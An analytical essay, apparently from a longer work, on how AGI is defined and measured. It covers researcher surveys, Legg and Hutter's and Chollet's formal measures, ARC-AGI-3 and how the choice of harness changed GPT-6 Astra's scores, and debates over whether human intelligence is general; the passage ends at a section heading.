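Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on how a question describes human-level performance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about it in two ways. Asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers ("full automation of labour"), they gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2116.

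The order makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation of occupations should arrive no later than the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers put it about 70 years later. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because the researchers were told to consider whether automating occupations was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They were also told to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

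The earlier questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, the 774 people who answered this version had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Respondents may also have thought of a job as more than its tasks, since a worker has to decide what to do next and fit everything together, although a strict reading of "every task" would count deciding what to do next as a task.

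*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of 352 researchers, found the same gap. It reports a 50% chance of full automation in 122 years, compared with 45 years for machines that could do every task. The answers are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

Other surveys have used easier thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, includes a version in which machines need to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90% of those in a large occupational database. They have to do each task better than the median person paid to do it in 2019, but they don't have to do it more cheaply. The standard applies to machines "collectively", so a separate narrow program for each task would be enough, as in MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI.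 A forecast based on this wording is about automation, and it could come true without anyone building a single system with general abilities.

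## What changes if AGI is defined by its ability to learn?

A learning definition of AGI would exclude that collection of narrow programs. Testers also wouldn't have to list every task in advance, because they would judge how a system learns a task it couldn't do before and how much help it needs. But "self-learning", the word used in the popular description, has several meanings, and the AI systems of 2026 are self-learning in only some of them.

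### What "self-learning" can mean

One meaning of a system teaching itself is training before release. A developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the text well. Further training rewards the model for results that software can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. The system teaches itself in the sense that nobody programs its skills by hand. But people choose the data, set the exercises and decide when to stop, and the weights normally stay fixed after release.

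Learning can also mean learning within a task. If someone gives an LLM the rules of a card game they have just invented, it can usually start playing, even though its weights don't change. The rules are in its context, the text the model can take into account at one time, and they are gone when the conversation ends.

Another, separate ability is to keep learning after release and retain the results. A new employee who works out the filing system on Monday still knows it on Friday. Some narrow programs have had this ability for decades. A spam filter that updates whenever its user marks a message as junk keeps what it learned, but it can only learn to recognize spam.

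General-purpose systems in 2026 are trained before release and can learn within a task, but they mostly rely on substitutes for lasting learning. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in 2025, and the usual remedy since then has been to store text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this works within a long conversation in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex. The model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation history, and when the history gets too long, a summary replaces it. Other products save notes between conversations. Good notes help a lot, but the model has to reread them each time, and it doesn't get better at anything they leave out. Companies can also train a new version on records of how people used the old one, in which case the company decides what the system learns.

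### A measure with no humans in it

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the formal measure from 2007, does not mention humans at all. It imagines an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The environment that supplies them can be anything a computer could simulate, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores in every such environment:

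Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected reward, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Without a weighting like this, the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite.

Goldfeder and colleagues classify this as a definition based on doing, and the formula does count only rewards. But the agent isn't told which environment it is in. A fixed routine will do well only in environments it happens to suit, so an agent must learn from experience to earn a high total reward.

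Suppose that only three environments existed.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.256 | 0.228 |

Agent A's total is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.256. Agent B does better in two of the three environments and has a much higher plain average (0.67 against 0.43), but A has the higher total because it excels in the simplest environment, which has the most weight.

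However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in this theory choosing a language means choosing a "reference machine". A language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard can describe chess briefly, while another has to spell out the board and every rule. Suppose a second language needs five bits for the first environment and two for the third. Agent A's total falls to 0.103 and B's rises to 0.316, so by this measure B is now about three times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

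A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language matters in other uses of K. The shortest programs for the same thing in two languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a translator from one language to the other. A translator of a thousand bits hardly matters when K is in the millions, but it matters a great deal in a sum where each extra bit halves a weight and the shortest programs have most of the weight. In the example, a difference of three bits changed a weight by a factor of eight.

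Jan Leike and Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, however foolish, there is a reference machine that gives it a score close to the highest possible. On that machine, a very short program produces a world that works normally as long as an agent behaves exactly as the foolish one would, but gives no further reward after the first departure. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

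In practice, probably nobody would use such a contrived machine, and languages people find natural may well give sensible rankings. But choosing a language because people find it natural relies on a human standard again.

The measure is also impossible to compute. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require running every shorter program to see what it produces. Some of those never finish, and no general method can identify which. Researchers can still test agents on a sample of environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes one such proposal, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically and accommodates agents of very different levels and speeds. The designer of such a test still has to decide which environments are likely to come up, and Leike and Hutter's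 objection applies to that decision too.

### Learning with too little time and knowledge

Hutter has also described AIXI, the agent that would score highest on a given reference machine. It considers every computable environment consistent with its observations so far and chooses the action with the best expected result across all of them. It would need unlimited computing power.

AIXI does not count as intelligent under the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, because it has unlimited time to compute. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. By insufficient he means that the system has limited hardware, that problems can arrive at any moment and need answers in time, and that their content may be something its designers never anticipated. A doctor on a night shift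 works under all of these conditions. Wang would not call a program that sorts a list by a proven method intelligent, however fast it ran, because it faces none of them.

This definition separates intelligence from skill more sharply than Legg and Hutter's does. An infant adapts constantly with very little knowledge, so it is intelligent long before it can do anything useful. A released LLM is a borderline case. It handles unforeseen requests with limited resources, but it adapts only within its context, and its weights don't change from one conversation to the next. The definition's weakness is that it provides no scale. A mouse also adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources, so deciding whether a machine has reached AGI requires some way to measure how much better than a mouse it is.

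### Chollet's efficiency measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking account of its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. He argued that a machine's skill at one task is a poor measure of its intelligence, because developers can raise that skill to almost any level with enough training data or hand-written knowledge.

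Priors are whatever the system already has that helps with the task before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave for the learner to work out. If the examples already contain every case that will come up, the difficulty is zero. For a single task, and leaving out weights for the task's importance and the level of skill required, his formula comes down to:

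generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard, with a difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1 each. One needs 0.2 units of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 1.1 units and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The first is four times as intelligent by this measure, although a performance test would score them the same. The full version of Chollet's formula defines all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

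Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet deliberately keeps humans as the reference. He concludes from the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems, that a measure of intelligence needs a limited range of tasks. He chooses human tasks because people can recognise and judge intelligent behaviour only on tasks they understand to some extent. A human reference also helps testers account for prior knowledge. Developmental psychologists have a fair idea of what people know from infancy, so testers can build tasks that require only that knowledge and compare how much further experience people and machines need. Chollet openly accepts that this approach is anthropocentric and argues that measurement is impossible without it. Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also relies on learning but isn't limited to human tasks.

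### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet published a test along with the theory. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), LLMs that answered straight away did badly for years, however large they grew. Progress came in 2024 from methods that adapt during the test. One of them, test-time training, briefly adjusts a model's weights on the puzzle's own examples, and it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. Models that write out long chains of reasoning then did better still. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, takes people about five minutes a puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

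Both versions eventually became vulnerable to training. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the ones that work. In Chollet's terms, this turns generalisation difficulty into priors. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle that contained only numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

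ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced puzzles with games. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The games draw only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and things that pursue goals, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

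The score depends on how many actions a player takes the first time it sees a game:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 would get 1%. In practice, testers stop a run at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but a game's score cannot exceed 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are only roughly equivalent because, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the score does not count internal computation. A system that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

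The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public who tried candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. They were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test if at least two of them finished it. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when an even number of people did.

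A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the estimate is plausible because many people never reach the later levels, which make up most of the score.

An early result suggested that machines could make progress without understanding much. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 12.58%, while most of the 1,200 or more human players succeeded. On the harder private games at the full launch, the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

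People also see a coloured picture, while models in these tests receive each frame as text, with 4,096 cells to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance depends on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees, citing a variant of one game in which Opus 4.6 scored zero without help and 97.1% with software from a team at Duke University. It takes this as proof that models can read the frames. But the Duke software let the model run code to extract and transform information from earlier frames, so it may have helped with perception as well as strategy. On another game, the model still scored zero with the same software.

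### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same private games, depending on the harness, the software that passes the model each frame and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
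|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes mainly from memory. OpenAI had investigated it in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds fewer than 43 frames, and a game can run to hundreds. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

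ARC Prize's standard harness for Astra carries forward the notes the model writes. The adapter also summarises long histories and preserves Astra's reasoning between moves, though ARC Prize cannot read that reasoning. Astra was also cheaper to run with the adapter, at $18,817 for its best score compared with $26,098 on the standard harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row of the table, where Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beat its own maximum-effort score on the standard harness by 34 points. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably comes from keeping a usable record of the game. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and others had published between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

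TNW's headline goes too far, though, because the adapter contains only the model's own earlier work and no strategies for the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar criticism, that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation and on software that rival developers cannot use. But preserving earlier work is not much like optimising a prompt, and it isn't unique to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had been using an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

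ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it thinks every model should face the same conditions, without settings designed by its own developer. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its visible notes. The first argument is good for ranking models. The second is harder to accept when comparing models with humans, because the human testers' thoughts weren't erased between moves. The testers had no notepad, but they had ordinary memory, and the adapter gives a model something closer to that. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

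The adapter result is therefore more informative about whether Astra learns new games as efficiently as people. At maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra's notes suggest how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and recorded the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans.

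Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is probably above the average person's. If the average tester scored about 48% on the public games, the average on the harder private ones was probably no higher.

### Why a near-perfect score does not settle the matter

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score has almost no room to improve. ARC Prize agrees and calls the result a major milestone, but does not claim that the model is AGI. It had said at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas many problems outside the test have no agreed criterion for success.

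The test also covers only learning within a task. Astra carries what it learns from one level to the next, but the score doesn't measure whether playing fifty games makes it better at the fifty-first, or whether it would remember the first game a month later. A system could score 100% with no lasting learning. Anyone who thinks, as Wang does, that AGI must keep learning can accept the result and still say that the main requirement is untested.

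The score also doesn't measure everything in Chollet's formula. Counting actions is a fair measure of experience, but priors are much harder to estimate. The designers tried to hold them constant by using only ideas that people have from infancy and by keeping most games private. But Astra's priors come from training that outsiders cannot inspect. If that training included practice on thousands of home-made games in a similar style, it would have increased Astra's priors, and the score would not account for the increase. This is only a possibility, and the results on the private games make simple memorisation unlikely.

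The other omission is resources, which matter more to Wang than to Chollet. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. In September 2026, then, Astra needed fewer moves than a person to learn but cost more than 20 times as much. That gap may not last, because the price of running a given level of AI tends to fall quickly.

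In March 2026, before Astra, the foundation had given a deeper reason for doubting that reasoning models were close to AGI. It argued that they could automate a field only if their training covered its subject matter and the field provided exact feedback on what was correct. Human reasoning, it said, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against the claim about training, but less against the claim about feedback, since players can see when they have completed a level. The foundation also overstated the contrast with people, whose reasoning can depend on the subject too. In the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, most people fail to pick the cards that would test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when the rule is about who may drink alcohol.

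The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and it expects to need a new test each time machines close the gap on the old one. Critics could call this moving the goalposts. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, which gives the series a possible end point. ARC Prize's ideas for its next tests include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Very few people could improve a leading AI model, so a machine that failed a test of self-improvement might still learn as well as any ordinary person.

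## Is human intelligence general enough to be the measure?

Most definitions of AGI assume that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun has disputed this since at least 2019. On December 15, 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in the February 2026 paper that proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

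LeCun and Hassabis agree more about the technology than this exchange suggests. LeCun does not believe language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, but not through models built exactly like today's. Their disagreement is about whether the human mind is general.

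### The case that humans are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues start from evolution, which made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as moving around, handling objects and planning. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, like walking, are hard for computers, while some things people find hard, like chess, are much easier for them. Walking is a hard problem that feels simple to people because they evolved to do it well.

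People can also learn things their ancestors never did, such as surgery and plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and think adaptation is the right thing to focus on, but they argue that people adapt well only within the range evolution favoured. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet it is not particularly difficult to write a program that easily beats him, so he is good at chess only relative to other humans. LeCun attributes this to people lacking the memory to explore the huge tree of possible moves that good play requires.

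LeCun argues that people nevertheless feel general because the tasks they cannot do never occur to them. "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", he said on the podcast, as quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025).

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well people do one thing, not how many different things they can do. A decathlete who would lose every event to a specialist is still an all-rounder. Hassabis finds it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun could answer that people naturally invent games that suit them, but that is harder to argue for a 747.

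*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a better example from Chollet. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are equally easy to state and involve the same points, so a lack of memory does not obviously explain the difference. People seem to have an instinct only for finding the shortest route.

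Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that it is circular to define generality in human terms and then hold up humanity as the ideal case. But people learn many words from examples before they can define them. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made this point in a 2026 essay in *Nature*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, writing that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries", and that humans are such a case while a pocket calculator is not. This is a good defence of calling humans general, but it doesn't show that they are general enough to serve as the limit of what AI should aim for.

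### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis's main argument is that a general system's architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow the same rules, and so could carry out any program a computer can.

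A person working through a computer's steps by hand, one a second without sleeping, would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a processor that does a billion steps a second. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

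The argument also applies to an old laptop with only a card game installed, which is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense but which nobody calls generally intelligent. The laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but somebody has to supply the program. Hassabis speaks of *learning* anything computable, which means finding the right program from experience. People have done this in a great many fields, and that record is much better evidence for their generality than the comparison with Turing machines. Hassabis also concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning.

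### Counting the tasks nobody can do

An argument by LeCun seems to show that people are highly specialised. A task might have several yes-or-no inputs, such as symptoms that a patient has or lacks, and a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to operate. A function assigns an answer to every possible pattern of inputs. Each extra input doubles the number of patterns, and each extra pattern doubles the number of functions.

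| Inputs | Patterns | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 |

The last number has 315,653 digits. Suppose a person can learn any function whose rule fits into 10,000 bits, or roughly 200 words of English. There are fewer than 2^10,001 such rules, so they cover less than one function in 2^1,038,575. Someone who could memorise a million bits could still represent less than one function in 2^48,575.

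A full list of answers for a function with only 20 inputs takes up just 128 kilobytes, and a brain may have the raw capacity to store it. That isn't possible in LeCun's own version, given on AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He treats the roughly one million fibres of an optic nerve as yes-or-no inputs, which makes 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (In the recording he gives the first number for both.) A full list of answers for just one of these functions would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no brain could store it.

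No computer could hold it either. The argument therefore doesn't show that people are more specialised than machines, or than any other physical thing.

It also counts tasks that nobody would want done. Almost all of the functions are patternless, as if someone had tossed a coin for each answer, so knowing a million of the answers wouldn't help a learner predict the next one. Real diagnosis has patterns, because similar patients usually need similar treatment and most symptoms have nothing to do with most diseases. A doctor who cannot learn a patternless function isn't missing a skill, since the answers can only be memorized one by one.

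LeCun partly anticipates this reply. A physicist can describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and treats the unknown motion of the individual molecules as heat. LeCun suggests that this motion may have strong structure that people aren't equipped to perceive. If so, some tasks would have patterns that humans can't see. Such tasks would be much more interesting than the coin-toss functions, but counting functions cannot show how many of them exist.

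LeCun's thought experiment about scrambled vision gives a possible example. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive all the same information, but neighbouring points in the world would now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, which is a reasonable guess about how brains develop. Yet the scrambled picture still has structure, and software could recover much of the layout by checking which points tend to change together. So if he is right, the task is learnable but human vision is poorly built for it.

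### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, a name for several related results. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. In the learning version, every learning method is equally accurate on unseen cases when accuracy is averaged over all possible functions.

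The case with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. There are four patterns and 16 functions. A learner sees the right answers for three patterns and has to guess the fourth. Whatever those three answers are, exactly two of the 16 functions fit them, one with a yes for the fourth pattern and one with a no. If all 16 functions are equally likely, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, however skilled the learner is.

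Search means trying options one after another to find the best one, such as the lowest point in a landscape. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that across all possible landscapes, a method that heads uphill does better than one that heads downhill as often as it does worse.

These results hold when every problem is equally likely, an assumption Wolpert explicitly says he isn't recommending. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that it does not fit the real world at all. A data set has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program can produce it. Nearly all data sets drawn at random have high complexity and are impossible to learn from, but the real ones they examined could be compressed a great deal.

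They also tested whether a learner designed for one field could work in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, rearranged the numbers into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks found patterns that held up on new cases, even though the tables lack the spatial layout that such networks are designed to use. In another experiment, GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and even GPT models with random, untrained weights had some of this preference. A single learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in many unrelated fields, provided those fields contain simple patterns.

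Wolpert says that showing real problems aren't uniformly distributed does not establish which method suits them, and that earlier attempts to refute No Free Lunch with this kind of complexity theory assumed a particular distribution. Goldblum and colleagues do have evidence for their assumption, but it comes from data sets that people chose to collect, and people collect data where they expect to find something. LeCun could say this is another example of the blind spot he describes.

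The theorem has little bearing on the argument about AGI. It rules out a learner that beats every other learner on every problem, but hardly any definitions of AGI require one. It doesn't favour specialists over generalists either, because their average performance over all problems is the same. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

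Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. They present this as a restatement of No Free Lunch, but it is a separate argument, since No Free Lunch would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The resource argument also assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they conflict. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a general system loses to a specialist.

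*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and the resources allowed. LeCun's counting argument uses every possible function, while Hassabis's argument uses everything computable, with no limit on time or memory. Humans are hopelessly narrow by the first standard and completely general by the second, but so is almost any programmable computer with a decent learning algorithm. It would be more useful to know how many *structured* tasks people could learn in a realistic amount of time, but neither man has an estimate of that.

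### If humans are not general, what is human-level AI?

Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different. He imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explaining that most people can't either. By his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so humans are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can.

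He lists several candidates. Programs have estimated people's faces from their voices, worked out passwords from the sound of typing, and predicted age, gender and smoking status from photographs of the retina. AGI in his sense has no gaps for a superintelligence to fill, so he treats the two as the same and places human-level AI below them.

The examples show that an AI that matched humans would still have a lot to learn. But they apply only to people without computers, and people wrote all of those programs. Someone who counts tools as part of human ability, as many would count writing, can say that humans already do all of these things.

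Yampolskiy's definition also replaces a vague standard with one too strict for any machine to meet, though he is right that human-level AI is not the most general AI possible. A guessing game could run a copy of the player, predict its next guess, and make the opposite answer correct. A player that follows a fixed program without random choices would lose every round. Another player could win, because the correct answers form a fixed sequence that it could learn. Such a game can be built for every player that follows a fixed program without random choices, even a superintelligent one, so none of them would be general under his definition.

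### Could a machine understand what people cannot?

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. His argument also starts from Turing. The laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical process, and thinking is a physical process. He concludes that a more advanced mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and that people can make up for both with tools. He thinks that believing in a reality only a higher mind could understand is little better than believing in the supernatural.

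Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming for the opposing view. Hamming reasons that dogs can smell odours that people can't, and people can't see some wavelengths of light, so perhaps "there are thoughts we cannot think". But the comparison with light partly supports Deutsch, because people can't see X-rays but can detect them with instruments and understand them well.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from running a computation to understanding it. A clerk could carry out every step of an advanced mind's reasoning on paper and have no idea what it was about. John Searle made a similar point with his imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Deutsch would reply that people understand things by looking for a higher-level explanation rather than tracing every step, as a biologist explains a heart without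 following its atoms. That is often true, but the universality of computers does not guarantee that there is always an explanation humans can grasp.

Both sides could cite the four-colour theorem. In 1976, two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements. Deutsch could say that people understand why the proof works and needed the computer only for extra memory. A critic could say that nobody has ever held the whole proof in mind, and that some theorem might have a shortest proof so intricate that people couldn't follow even its plan.

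Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree less than they seem to. Yampolskiy means what people can learn to do unaided within a lifetime, while Deutsch means what they can understand with any tools and unlimited time. For example, nobody can work out a password from the sound of typing, but people can easily understand that different keys make slightly different sounds. To refute Deutsch, a machine would have to have an explanation that no person could ever grasp. It's hard to see how people could confirm that they had found one, since if they failed to understand it for fifty years, Deutsch could still say that they needed longer.

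Deutsch's claim therefore does little to support using humans as the measure of AGI. Tests and jobs have time limits, so a machine that understood in an afternoon what would take people a thousand years to understand would be far beyond human level for every practical purpose, even if he is completely right.

### What "anything important" leaves to humans

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of generality, and would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They reject any fixed list of abilities. Chollet thinks researchers should benchmark progress against human intelligence, but they disagree, because systems that improve by playing against themselves can pass the human level without imitating anyone. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works, but they don't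 insist on one design. They would also let AIs specialise, and argue that different systems should fold proteins and fold laundry.

This is in tension with their own definition, which covers *any* task humans can do, including work on proteins and doing laundry. That is a broader demand than many definitions of AGI make. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to read the definition as describing a learning system that can become whichever specialist someone needs. Such a system would have to be a very general learner, which is roughly what Hassabis means by "general".

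The definition also includes tasks beyond human ability if they have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues added this condition to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, such as the coin-toss functions. They don't define utility, but mention economic value and agreement within society as options. They say the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it greatly affects their measure. If one system learns chemistry quickly and languages slowly, and another does the reverse, the weight given to each subject determines which system counts as more intelligent.

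Both of their options leave people to decide what is important, so the standard still depends partly on humans. It is much looser than human performance, though, because people often want things they don't know how to produce. A patient can value a cure without being able to design the drug, and the system that finds it may have to solve problems no human would have thought of. The blind spots LeCun describes would then affect only the choice of final goals. A task that served no purpose people could recognise would not count, however well a machine did it.

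## Has AGI already arrived, and why do experts disagree?

AGI arrived in 2023 by some published definitions, while no existing system qualifies by others. Much of the argument is therefore about what the term means, and people on opposite sides often agree about what the systems can do. But they also have a factual disagreement about how well the systems' abilities hold up outside tests.

### The claims from 2023 to 2026

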